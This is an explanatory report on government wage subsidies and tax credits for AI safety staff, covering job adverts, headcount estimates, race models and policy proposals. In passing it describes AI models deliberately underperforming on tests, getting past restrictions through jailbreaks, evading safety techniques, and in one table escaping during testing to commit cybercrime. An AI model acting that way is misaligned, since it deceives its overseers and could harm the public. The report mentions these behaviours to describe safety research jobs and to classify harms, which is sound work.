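# Wage subsidies for AI safety staff in companies

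## What a wage subsidy for AI safety staff would pay for

A wage subsidy is a payment, usually from a government, that covers part of what an employer pays a worker. Governments have long used such subsidies to encourage companies to hire researchers, apprentices and unemployed people. A subsidy for AI safety staff would cover part of the wages of people who study how AI systems could cause serious harm and who test the systems for signs of it. Many of these people work for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

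A wage subsidy is meant to get companies to hire more AI safety staff by lowering what those staff cost them. But a subsidized post may not add to the total number of safety staff, because the company may have planned to hire the person anyway or may take them from another safety team. How much this matters depends on what the posts are, how many exist and what they cost. A safety post here means a paid job whose main task is to research, test or reduce the dangers of AI systems.

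### Researchers and evaluators

Safety researchers look for ways to make AI systems behave as intended, and for ways those methods could fail. Anthropic's January 2026 job advert for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists some typical projects. In one, a researcher trains a language model to get around a safety technique and measures how often the model succeeds. In another, the researcher builds tools that measure how well new jailbreaks work, which are prompts that get a model past its restrictions. The researcher also helps write papers and runs experiments that feed into the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

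OpenAI advertises a job, *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, that concerns the prospect that AI systems will do much of the work of building their successors. The person hired would design monitoring that still works when the models are more capable than the people overseeing them. They would also try to break the company's own measurements of misbehaviour, for instance by checking whether a model can underperform on a test on purpose. The tasks also include prototyping technical methods for verifying that parties comply with future AI safety agreements.

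An evaluator tests particular AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Anthropic's August 2025 job advert, *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)*, describes this role at an AI developer. The team tests whether a model has crossed set thresholds in cybersecurity, biological and chemical research, and self-replication without human help. Much of the job is software engineering. The evaluator connects the model to new tools to bring out its full abilities, runs thousands of variants of a test at once, and contributes to reports that inform whether to release the model.

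Evaluators also work for organisations outside AI companies. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that assesses AI capabilities and risks, described one such job, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, in August 2026. The evaluator runs models on tasks, checks the transcripts for errors and writes up the results for developers, regulators and the public. The daily work is similar to that of Anthropic's evaluator, but METR does not sell the models it tests. A subsidy restricted to companies would exclude METR.

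The two kinds of job overlap (Anthropic's researchers also assess models before release), and safety work as a whole has no clear boundary either. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* would turn real failures of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, into training material that prevents similar failures. The researcher would work closely with the capabilities teams, which make the company's models more able. An agent that makes fewer harmful mistakes is both safer and a better product, so OpenAI would have a commercial reason to fill this post even without a subsidy.

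### How many posts there are and what they cost

No frontier developer publishes a count of its safety staff. The most recent outside estimate comes from *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg opinion column. The companies declined to give Olson figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to produce some. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. The 373 made up a little over 3% of the four companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000.

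This count includes some people it shouldn't and misses others. Glass.ai counted people on temporary fellowships and participants in bug bounties, who earn rewards for finding flaws, and some of these would not hold a safety post in the sense used here. Its search of public profiles also misses people whose job titles don't show that they work on safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again gave no figures of their own. Anthropic said that safety work runs through all its key teams, so 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risk. That may well be true, but a company would be expected to say so in reply to a critical column, and nobody outside the company can check it.

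A second count, based on the research field, gives much smaller numbers for the same companies. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on an online forum, estimates that technical AI safety has about 600 full-time equivalents worldwide, up from about 300 in 2022. (A further 500 or so work on policy, governance and advocacy.) It puts 40 of the technical staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The author based the figure for each organisation on its team page, LinkedIn presence and published research, and calls it an intuitive guess. Most of the other technical staff work at universities, non-profits, small companies and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

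For Anthropic, one method gives 40 people, another gives 119, and the company says the true number is higher. Different definitions probably explain most of the gap. The forum post covers teams that work full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Glass.ai also counted people who keep systems secure or who try to prevent harm to users' mental health. But the forum post's count is probably too low even by its own definition. One reader replied that Google DeepMind's safety team had passed 40. Another noticed that the author had always revised past years' figures upwards, and suggested that the current figure might be 50 to 100% too low, which would put the worldwide technical total between 900 and 1,200.

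Pay is easier to establish, because the employers print salary ranges in their adverts.

| Post | Employer | Advertised salary | Date of advert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher, recursive self-improvement | OpenAI | $380,000–$500,000 | October 2026 |
| Researcher, agent safety | OpenAI | $380,000–$500,000 | Undated |
| Researcher, alignment | Anthropic | $315,000–$340,000 | January 2026 |
| Evaluator inside a developer | Anthropic | $280,000–$425,000 | August 2025 |
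| Evaluator at an outside body | METR | $286,000–$503,000 | August 2026 |

Anthropic has since raised the salary range for its alignment researchers to between $350,000 and $500,000. METR's base pay is competitive with that of the top AI companies, according to its *Careers* page. But as a non-profit, METR cannot offer shares.

Stock adds a lot to the cost of employing a researcher. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, put OpenAI's stock-based pay at an average of $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 employees. That average covers all staff, and a few very large awards could pull it well above what a typical safety researcher receives. A researcher with a salary of $440,000, the middle of OpenAI's range, and the average amount of stock would cost the company about $1.9 million a year. A subsidy of a quarter of a $500,000 salary would be $125,000, or about 6%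 of the salary and stock combined. These figures exclude the cost of computing power for the researcher's experiments.

The uncertainty about headcount makes the budget uncertain too. The forum post's count of 85 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI implies about $43 million a year in salaries, at $500,000 each. Glass.ai's count of 373, which includes xAI, implies about $187 million. A government that promised to pay a fixed share of safety salaries could therefore face a bill more than four times as high under one count as under the other, and companies would have an incentive to use the wider definition of safety staff.

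### Grants, credits and outside money

The simplest form of support is a grant for each post. An employer submits a job description, an official decides whether the job qualifies, and the government pays a fixed sum or a share of the salary for a set period. The official can reject a weak application before the government spends any money. But the employer has to wait for a decision, and the government needs staff who can tell a safety post from an ordinary engineering job with a safety title.

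With a tax credit, the company hires first, works out its own eligible wages and subtracts the credit from its tax bill. The tax authority checks some claims afterwards. An ordinary credit against tax on profits does little for a company that makes losses and owes no such tax. To help these companies, legislators can make the credit refundable, so that the tax authority pays it out in cash, or apply it to payroll taxes, which employers owe whether or not they make a profit. Proposals for AI safety tax credits take this general approach.

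Third, an outside funder, such as a charitable foundation or a public body, could pay for the whole post. The funder could then choose the subject of the work, and perhaps the person, while the company supplies a desk and access to its models. People can also work inside a company without being employed by it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic announced a plan to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. These evaluators would verify Anthropic's safety practices and report incidents. Whether they count as safety staff "in" the company is partly a matter of definition, but who pays them bears on how freely they can report.

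Direct public employment differs from all of these because it adds to the supply of safety work without reducing any company's wage bill. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, hires evaluators itself, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that it has about 50 technical staff.

Companies already get help with the cost of safety researchers through general research tax credits. In the United States, Section 41 of the tax code gives a credit for qualified research spending, which includes researchers' wages. Its legal tests do not distinguish between researchers who look for flaws in a model and those who make it more powerful, and both can qualify.

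Suppose a general credit is worth 10% of salary, and a safety researcher and a capability researcher each cost $500,000. After the credit, each costs $450,000. The company can afford more research but has no new reason to prefer one researcher to the other. If it spends the saving in the same proportions as before, most of it will go to capabilities. A subsidy for safety posts alone would make safety researchers cheaper relative to capability researchers. If the subsidy covered 25% of salary, the company could hire four safety researchers for the price of three capability researchers.

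The general credit also covers more than wages. In *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026), law professor Andrew Leahey described OpenAI's request that the US Treasury change the rule on rented computers. Under the present rule, a company can claim for a computer only if someone else owns and operates it, it is off the company's premises, and the company is not its "primary user". Developers often reserve whole blocks of computing capacity in other firms' data centres, so they risk failing the last test. Leahey thinks OpenAI is right, and he has a good case on the tax principle. But because training large models takes so much computing, a wider credit for computing would probably favour capabilities over safety and so work against a safety wage subsidy.

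US law excludes research from the general research credit to the extent that a grant or another party funds it. A company that accepted a grant for a safety post could therefore lose part of its credit on the same salary, and the grant would then be worth somewhat less to the company than its face value.

### Four terms and a worked example

Economists use a few terms to evaluate such subsidies. Additionality is the extent to which a subsidy produces results that would not have happened without it. Deadweight is the share of subsidised posts that would have existed anyway, or the share of subsidy money spent on them. Displacement is the loss of safety posts or staff elsewhere because subsidised employers hire more. Incidence is how employers and employees split the benefit of a subsidy once wages have adjusted.

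To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a group of employers has 1,000 safety posts in total, each costing $500,000 a year, for a total of $500 million. Without a subsidy, they would have 1,200 posts next year, at a total cost of $600 million. A government now offers to pay 25% of the cost of a safety post, or $125,000 a year.

If the employers then report 1,260 posts, the subsidy has created 60, because 1,200 would have existed anyway. The government will be tempted to announce that it created 260. The example assumes the figure of 1,200, but in practice nobody can observe how many posts there would have been without the subsidy once it is in place.

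The numbers are illustrative. The $500,000 salary is at or near the top of most of the advertised ranges and excludes shares. Growth from 1,000 to 1,200 posts is 20% in a year, close to the 21% annual growth in technical safety staff that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* fitted to its data. The starting total of 1,000 is well above either count of safety staff at the frontier developers, but it keeps the arithmetic easy and leaves room for smaller companies that might also claim.

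## Why companies may employ too few safety staff

A company that hires a safety researcher pays the whole salary, but if the researcher's work prevents a disaster, most of the benefit may go to people who have no dealings with the company. Economists call such an effect on outsiders an externality, and it is a standard reason for a subsidy. Because the company weighs only its own costs and gains, it may stop hiring when further posts would still be worth more to society than they cost.

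### The harm a company does not pay for

In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue for a tax credit for AI safety research. They argue that AI developers keep the rewards of powerful systems while the public bears the gravest risks. In their view, this explains why developers spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe. The ratio alone doesn't prove that developers spend too little on safety, because nobody knows what the right ratio is.

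The possible harm is very large compared with a salary. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value that US policymakers put on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or $30 trillion in a country of 300 million people. A company's shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, which is far less. At the same value per life, a $500,000 safety post would be worth its cost if it cut the risk of everyone in the country dying by one in six billion. Almost any post that reduced the risk at all would meet this standard, but it is hard to know whether a post does reduce it.

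Safety research can also help a company's competitors. If a company develops and publishes a better way to detect misbehaviour in its models, other companies can use it without paying for the research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists these spillovers and the high initial cost of safety research among the reasons to expect too little of it.

Safety staff can also cost a company sales. An evaluator who finds a dangerous ability in a new model may delay its release, and rivals can win customers in the meantime. If the model would earn $100 million a month, a one-month delay costs the company the equivalent of 800 subsidies of $125,000 each. A wage subsidy reduces the cost of employing the evaluator, but not the cost of acting on the evaluator's findings.

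Even a very large risk may not persuade a company to slow down. If a developer expects a rival to release an equally dangerous system when it holds back, it faces the same risk either way, and waiting affects only who gets the prize for being first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a mathematical version of this argument, in which the catastrophe appears in every competitor's payoff and so cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. But if one developer's caution makes the catastrophe less likely, the risk still gives that developer some reason to wait.

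### Harms that customers and courts already punish

Many AI failures cost the developer or its customers money, so companies have good reason to prevent them without a subsidy. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. In one example, a travel agency's chatbot gives customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. This damages the agency's reputation, so the agency will pay for extra safety training or pay the supplier more for a safer model. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads such businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. The supplier, however, may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates give it only part of what its safety work is worth to the businesses.

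In Tsoy's model, subsidising the supplier's safety work can fail to make the chatbot safer, because each business aims for a certain level of safety and provides whatever the supplier leaves undone. If the target is 100 units and the supplier provides 40, the business provides 60. If a subsidy raises the supplier's contribution to 50, the business cuts its own to 50 and the chatbot is no safer than before. The subsidy raises the total only once the supplier does so much that the businesses stop doing safety work of their own.

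Tsoy restricts the model to lower-impact errors, such as toxic language and bad advice, and leaves out catastrophic risks. Trout explains that the difference matters because customers can avoid a product that harms them, while outsiders harmed by it must rely mostly on the courts. Courts can't make a company pay more than it owns, so it has less reason to prevent a disaster whose damage would exceed its assets. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of this effect.

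| Harm | Who suffers | Example from Trout | What pushes the company to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | Customers | A model's faulty advice causes minor harm | Lost sales, reputation, liability |
| Small and frequent | Outsiders | A model reproduces copyrighted material | Mainly liability |
| Rare, above $100 million | Customers | A coding agent adds a bug that shuts down many systems | Lost sales, and liability up to what the company owns |
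| Rare, above $100 million | Outsiders | A model escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes | Mainly liability, up to what the company owns |

Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has a commercial interest in arguing that insurers could fill some of these gaps, but the distinction between the four kinds of harm doesn't depend on that argument. Reputation is also weaker protection than it looks, because a serious accident would damage the whole industry and the developer responsible would bear only part of that loss.

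The externality argument for a subsidy is weak for posts like OpenAI's agent safety researcher, whose work makes the product more reliable. It is much stronger for evaluators who test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic already employs such evaluators, so private incentives produce some of these posts. The argument implies that companies will employ too few, but it doesn't show how large the shortfall is.

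### When cheaper inputs make a race less safe

A subsidy makes one input to AI development cheaper. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, 2023) model how cheaper inputs affect safety when companies compete to be first. The input in their model is compute (the processing power used to train and run AI systems), not labour. They chose compute partly because companies can respond more easily to a change in its price than to a change in researchers' wages.

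Each company divides its compute between performance and safety. If it spends an amount C on performance and an amount S on safety, its levels of performance (p) and safety (s) are:

p = B × C^β

s = A × S^α ÷ p^θ

B and A are the company's productivity in each kind of work. The exponents β and α determine how fast performance and safety grow with compute. At a value of 0.5, a company needs four times as much compute to double either one. θ determines how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. When θ is zero, a more capable system is no harder to make safe, but when it is high, every gain in performance requires a lot of extra safety work.

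A company's level of safety, s, is the odds that it does not cause a disaster. An s of 4 means odds of four to one, or a probability of 80%. In the main version of the model, any company can cause a disaster, so the probability that none does, σ, is the product of the companies' individual probabilities of not causing one.

The companies compete for a prize worth 1. A company's chance of winning, q, is its share of everyone's performance: a company with a performance of 60 against a rival's 40 has a 60% chance. A disaster wipes out the prize and costs each company an amount d. The expected payoff is therefore:

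σq − (1 − σ)d − the cost of compute

Companies in this model care about safety because they would lose the prize if a disaster happened. But compute improves a company's chance of beating its rivals only if it is spent on performance rather than safety.

Suppose compute gets cheaper and a company doubles the amounts it uses for safety and for performance. The extra safety compute multiplies s by 2^α, but the extra performance makes safety harder and divides s by 2^(θβ). Safety therefore falls on balance if θβ > α, or equivalently θ > α/β. Jensen and colleagues find that this condition also holds when companies choose how to divide their compute. If the companies are identical, cheaper compute lowers the probability of a safe outcome when θ > α/β and raises it when θ < α/β.

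For example, let α and β both be 0.5, so that the threshold for θ is 1. If θ is 1.5, doubling all compute multiplies the odds of safety by about 0.84. Odds of 4 to 1 become 3.4 to 1, and the probability that this company avoids a disaster falls from 80% to 77%. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling raises the probability from 80% to 83%.

Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by solving the model on a computer for many sets of values, but did not prove them mathematically. There is also little research on how safety improves with compute, so nobody can say with confidence which side of the threshold today's developers are on.

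The result applies most directly to support that makes all AI research cheaper, such as the general research tax credit. A subsidy for safety posts makes only safety work cheaper, so it should raise S relative to C. The warning still applies to any money the subsidy frees for other uses. Safer development also indirectly gives every company more reason to spend on performance. In the payoff formula, a company receives the prize only if no disaster happens, so winning is worth more when development is safer.

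A funder might prefer to support only the most careful company, which works in an extreme case. If one company's compute becomes cheap enough, its rivals can hardly compete, the favoured company no longer has to hurry, and the probability of a safe outcome approaches 100%. But this assumes that the prize has a fixed value, so that the leader gains nothing from improving performance further. It would also take an enormous subsidy, far more than a quarter of each safety researcher's salary.

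A moderate subsidy can reduce overall safety. Jensen and colleagues compare two companies, one of which is more careful because it expects a disaster to cost it twice as much as the other does. They then halve the price of compute for one of the two. If the careful company gets the discount, the other falls behind and cuts back on safety to keep up, and the careful company may not be able to make up for the extra risk. If the less careful company gets the discount, it has a lead and so less need to take risks, while the careful company still won't sacrifice much safety to catch up. In one of their examples, giving the discount to the less careful company was better for overall safety than giving it to the careful one, for every value of θ they tried.

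With other values for productivity, the careful company became the better choice when θ was high. It was also the better choice when its rival thought safety was trivially easy and only the winner of the race could cause a disaster. In *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, a blog post on the same model, Jensen is not sure what causes the backfiring, but he suspects the assumption that a company can cause a disaster even if it loses. If companies that fell behind gave up, as in some earlier models, helping the careful one would be safer.

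A wage subsidy open to every company would unintentionally favour the company with the most safety staff, which would receive the most money. Anthropic would receive almost a third of the money, based on Glass.ai's count of safety staff at four developers. This should worry its rivals much less than giving Anthropic cheap compute would, as long as Anthropic spends the money on safety.

### The number of companies and the speed of the race

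Jensen and colleagues keep the number of companies fixed in each scenario, while *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) varies it. In the paper's model, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each company divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, the industry puts a larger share into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe if it arrives.

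In this model, giving each company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on risk depends on whether the number of companies is above or below a critical level. Below that level, a company can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because they would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway and may as well try to win. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, explains that extra resources may improve safety when there are few companies, because developers then spend some of them on safety as well as speed.

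A safety wage subsidy comes with conditions that these extra resources don't have, so it should work better than a gift of money. But if companies can evade the conditions, the effect depends on the number of competitors, and nobody knows what the critical number is in practice. A subsidy generous enough to attract new developers into the race could make the problem worse.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) provides the most direct test of what more safety work achieves during a race. Its model has three developers and covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research produces knowledge that makes later AI systems less dangerous, so a slower race gives this knowledge more time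 to accumulate.

With three developers, each takes account of only a third of the danger its own speed adds, but keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier, including a better chance of winning the commercial prize. In Gan's baseline, a developer accepts a month's delay only if it removes at least 8.3 percentage points of accumulated hazard, a measure of risk added up over the whole period. If the developers chose a common speed to maximise their joint payoff, they would accept the same delay for a reduction of only 0.25 points. Competition for the prize accounts for most of the difference.

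Gan then requires every developer to spend more of its compute on safety:

| Compute spent on safety | Compute spent on capability research in the race | Risk of catastrophe in the race | Risk under a common limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

A safety share of 25% at every developer cuts the risk from 75% to 53.6%, even though the developers race faster and leave no compute for customers. Adding a common limit on speed lowers it to 4.1%. Most of the reduction comes from the limit, which lowers the risk to 5.8% even if the safety share stays at 5%.

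But this limit is very severe. It lets developers spend only 0.06% of their compute on capability research, and it lengthens the period from 18 months to 69. A limit that delays the end of the period by at most a year lowers the risk only to 47%, with the safety share still at 5%. That is not far below the 53.6% that Gan gets from the higher safety share alone. Compared with a limit that governments might plausibly agree on, extra safety work looks much better than it would seem from the 4.1%.

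Developers also speed up when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels some of the benefit. If each month of research yielded a quarter more safety knowledge and developers kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Across Gan's tests of more productive research, the speedup cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain in safety.

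Gan presents his inputs as illustrations, not estimates. He took the 75% risk and the 18-month period from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the developers would spend half their compute on capability research. When he starts with a 25% risk instead, a common limit lowers it to 3.8%. The comparisons between policies are more useful than the percentages.

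The model also can't show that developers choose too little safety work, because Gan sets the safety share himself. It shows what would happen if they did more, and a wage subsidy would probably increase safety work far less than fivefold. In the earlier worked example, the subsidy raised the number of posts by 5%. If safety compute grew in proportion, from 5% to 5.25% of the total, safety knowledge would build up about 1.2% faster, because in Gan's formula half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. This gain could still be worth the money on Jones's figures, but it would hardly change the race.

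### Paying for safety work or for safe results

Governments could also reward companies for how safe they are, or penalise them for falling short. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, Jensen's short summary of follow-up work with Emery-Xu and Trager, compares three policies. The first makes inputs to safety research cheaper but doesn't help with performance. The second subsidises all of a company's spending, but only if an auditor certifies that its plans will reach a set level of safety. Under the third, companies that fail the audit pay a penalty.

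Safety-only subsidies, certification and penalties all generally improve safety more than a discount on compute that companies can use as they like. Certification and penalties can achieve significantly more safety than the safety-only subsidy, at significantly lower cost. A wage subsidy for safety staff is a safety-only subsidy, so by this ranking it is better than general support but may be the weakest of the three targeted policies.

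Certification has an advantage over a wage subsidy because a company must reach the required safety level after it has received the support. A company that uses the support to race ahead and becomes less safe no longer qualifies. Its rivals can qualify for the same support, so they also have less reason to respond recklessly. Under a wage subsidy, a company could employ more safety staff, release a more dangerous model and still collect the money.

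Penalties may even benefit the companies that face them. Each might prefer a slower, safer race but fear that a rival will cut corners, and a penalty makes that less likely. Jensen and colleagues describe earlier work by Han and co-authors in which both taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can reduce risk, but only the taxes can hold back innovation too much. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) also finds that rewards for safe companies may speed up development while keeping their choices safe. Whether the extra speed is a benefit depends on how dangerous development remains when companies follow the rules.

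Certification and penalties both need a standard, and models give different results when it is too low. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a weak standard can reduce safety in a market with one developer of general-purpose technology and one business that adapts it. Tsoy finds no such effect in a model with several competing businesses and different assumptions about the cost of safety, but he assumes that regulators enforce the standard perfectly.

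Determining whether a model is safe requires auditors who are able to judge this and have no reason to be lenient. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns that under several US state schemes, developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. A certifier that fails too many models could then lose its customers. A wage subsidy avoids this problem because a tax authority can check from payroll records whom a company employs and what it pays them. The authority would still have to decide which employees do safety work.

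## Which jobs and employers would qualify

Before a government can subsidise the wages of safety staff, it has to define safety staff in terms an official can check. The definition greatly affects the cost, as the gap between Glass.ai's count and the forum post's showed. A subsidy also gives companies a reason to describe existing jobs so that they fit the definition, a practice known as relabelling.

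### Titles, tasks and hours

A rule based on job titles is the easiest to apply, because an official only has to check the title in the employment contract against a list. But a company can change a title for free, and today's titles are a poor guide to the work. If the title had to include the word "safety", OpenAI would receive a subsidy for its agent safety researcher, whose work also improves its product, while Anthropic would receive nothing for a Frontier Red Team engineer who tests models for dangerous abilities in biology.

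A rule by task bases eligibility on what the person mainly does, as the definition of a safety post does. It is harder to abuse than a rule by title, because the company has to describe the work and an official can later ask to see it. But a small difference in a person's work can decide whether the company gets the subsidy at all. If the subsidy is $125,000 a year, the company gets the full amount for a researcher who spends 55% of the year on safety and nothing for one who spends 45%.

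Under an hours-based rule, the subsidy applies to the share of time each person spends on safety, so the company would receive $68,750 and $56,250 for the same two researchers. The company then has to record everyone's hours, and some hours serve both safety and sales.

The choice of rule matters most for jobs near the boundary. An interpretability researcher may find a dangerous tendency in a model that does not appear in its answers. The same research can help engineers make the model more capable, but this job is still one of the easier ones to classify.

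An engineer who trains models to follow instructions is harder to classify. The engineer collects examples of good answers and adjusts the model until it gives similar ones. One round of this training can teach a model both to refuse to help make a weapon and to lay out a spreadsheet as the customer asked. Few people would pay for a chatbot that ignored instructions, so the company would employ this engineer even without the subsidy.

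One security engineer at an AI company may look after staff laptops while another protects a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief could use to run a copy. Protecting the weights makes the public safer if it keeps a dangerous model away from criminals, but it also protects some of the company's most valuable property.

| Job | Rule by title | Rule by main task | Rule by hours |
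|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researcher | Qualifies if the list includes the title | Usually qualifies | Most hours count |
| Engineer who trains models to follow instructions | Qualifies if the company calls the work "alignment" | Usually fails | Hard to divide, because the same training serves both purposes |
| Security engineer | Depends on whether the list includes security | Qualifies if the engineer mainly protects dangerous models | Possible to divide by project |

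The main-task rule gives the most sensible results for these jobs, but only if the law names the dangers that the work must address. Faivre and Cen (2026) make a similar point about AI taxes in general in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. They count measurement problems among the pitfalls and argue that lawmakers must match each tax to specific harms. If the subsidy law named the theft of model weights, for example, an engineer who guards the weights would qualify, but one who looks after laptops would not.

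### Developers, outside evaluators and small companies

Frontier developers are the natural first employers to subsidize, because their staff can test a model before its release and change how it behaves. Officials could also check each claimant closely, since there would be only a handful. California law already places duties on "large frontier developers", so a subsidy could use that category.

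A subsidy for developers alone would leave out METR and other outside evaluators. Even if METR qualified, a credit against tax on profits would not help it, because non-profits generally pay no such tax. A government could instead give METR grants, or let developers claim the fees they pay to outside evaluators. Fees are easier to verify than an employee's tasks, because the evaluator's accounts should show the same payment. But a developer could choose a lenient evaluator, a problem the Institute for Law & AI raised about certifiers.

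Opening the subsidy to every company would help small firms that build safety tools and struggle to match frontier developers' salaries. It would also cover any business that employs someone to check its chatbot's answers. Such businesses already have commercial reasons to invest in safety, as Tsoy's model shows, so these jobs would be poor candidates for a subsidy. A government could exclude most of these businesses by admitting small companies only if safety research or testing is their main business.

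### A 25% credit for eight kinds of research

The US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a 25% tax credit on investment in AI security research and responsible development in a short proposal titled *AI Security Tax Incentive*. Axios reported in March 2025 that the group was starting to press Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget reconciliation package, a large tax and spending bill.

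The proposal defines eligible work by research area, and each of the three jobs could fit at least one:

| Research area | What it covers | Job that could fit |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance | Oversight frameworks and risk management | |
| AI security | Protection against attacks and unauthorised access | Security engineer |
| AI safety | Robustness and fail-safe mechanisms | |
| Bias and fairness | Ways to find and reduce discrimination | |
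| AI alignment | Ways to make AI systems align with human values | Engineer who trains models to follow instructions |
| Transparency | Interpretability and explainability | Interpretability researcher |
| Data privacy | Methods that preserve privacy | Security engineer, for some projects |
| Human-AI collaboration | Effective ways for people and AI to interact | Engineer who trains models to follow instructions |

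An engineer who trains models to follow instructions could qualify for the credit in two ways, although companies have the strongest commercial reason to fill this job. A company that can choose freely among the eight areas will probably expand the ones that also improve its products. Several areas, such as data privacy, have little to do with catastrophic risks, where the case for a subsidy is strongest.

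The credit applies to "investments", which could include computing power as well as wages. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's longer explanation, restricts the credit to companies that develop frontier models and have research programmes in these areas, so METR and small safety companies could not claim it. The group does not specify whether a developer could claim for the fees it pays them.

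To qualify, a developer must spend more on eligible research than it did the year before. It must also publish its findings, though it may redact them for security reasons. It must maintain a public safety framework that covers risk assessment, security, bias, transparency, ethical commitments, human oversight and incident response. Haykel would also require the developer to state in advance what it will do if a model crosses a threshold for dangerous capabilities.

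Publication is the proposal's main safeguard against work that only looks like safety research. Haykel argues that it lets outsiders assess whether the credit is paying for meaningful research. It should also discourage subsidy claims for work on commercial training methods, which companies would rather keep secret. But this safeguard works badly for evaluators who test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They cannot safely publish much of what they find, and a heavily redacted report gives outsiders little to assess.

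The framework requirement would change little at the largest developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had such frameworks when Haykel wrote, and California now requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it.

The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, would run the credit and enforce its conditions. They could consult other agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, on the definitions. The credit would expire after ten years to encourage a review of whether it had worked.

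Haykel's worked example leaves the value of the credit unclear. A fictional developer called Matrix has an income of $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on eligible research. Haykel takes 25% of the $40 million, which is $10 million, and treats that amount as income on which Matrix owes no tax. At the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%, the possibilities are:

- With no incentive, Matrix owes $210 million.
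- With $10 million of its income exempt, Matrix owes $207.9 million and saves $2.1 million.
- With a true credit of $10 million, Matrix owes $200 million and saves $10 million.

The exemption is therefore worth 5.25% of the eligible spending. For a researcher on $500,000, that is $26,250, compared with $125,000 from a true 25% credit. Haykel gives the exemption only as one example of how to apply the credit, and also suggests refundable or transferable versions for loss-making companies, so the group may not have intended such a small benefit. Congress would have to specify whether companies get an exemption or a true credit.

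Congress does not appear to have enacted any part of the proposal, though the evidence for this is indirect. In their 2026 article, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel still call the tax code "largely absent" from debates about AI safety.

### Credits for safety spending and for research staff

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel combine their credit for safety research with incentives for customers who buy secure AI products. They would take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and use the money for public safety work. Their 2025 draft, whose abstract appears in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*, also included escalating tax penalties.

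Doron Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the draft, says qualifying spending would include research on alignment and interpretability, tests of whether systems can withstand attacks, and staff training in secure design. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel took the idea partly from a US tax credit for developing drugs for rare diseases, which companies would otherwise neglect. They accept that the comparison is imperfect, because safety research lacks the clear regulatory endpoints of drug development.

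They would start with broad categories of spending that officials can verify and refine them as the field matures, because they think waiting for perfect measures would favour capabilities work in the meantime. That is a fair argument against delay, but broad categories also make it easiest for companies to relabel other work as safety work, and companies that benefit from them will resist narrower ones.

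According to Narotzki, the draft acknowledges that genuine safety efforts are hard to distinguish from superficial ones and that tax officials may lack the expertise to tell them apart. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel 2025) suggests that the IRS require detailed safety documentation, use industry benchmarks as they emerge, and draw on its experience of evaluating research claims. That experience would be of limited help because the general research credit treats safety and capability research alike, so IRS examiners have had no reason to learn to distinguish them.

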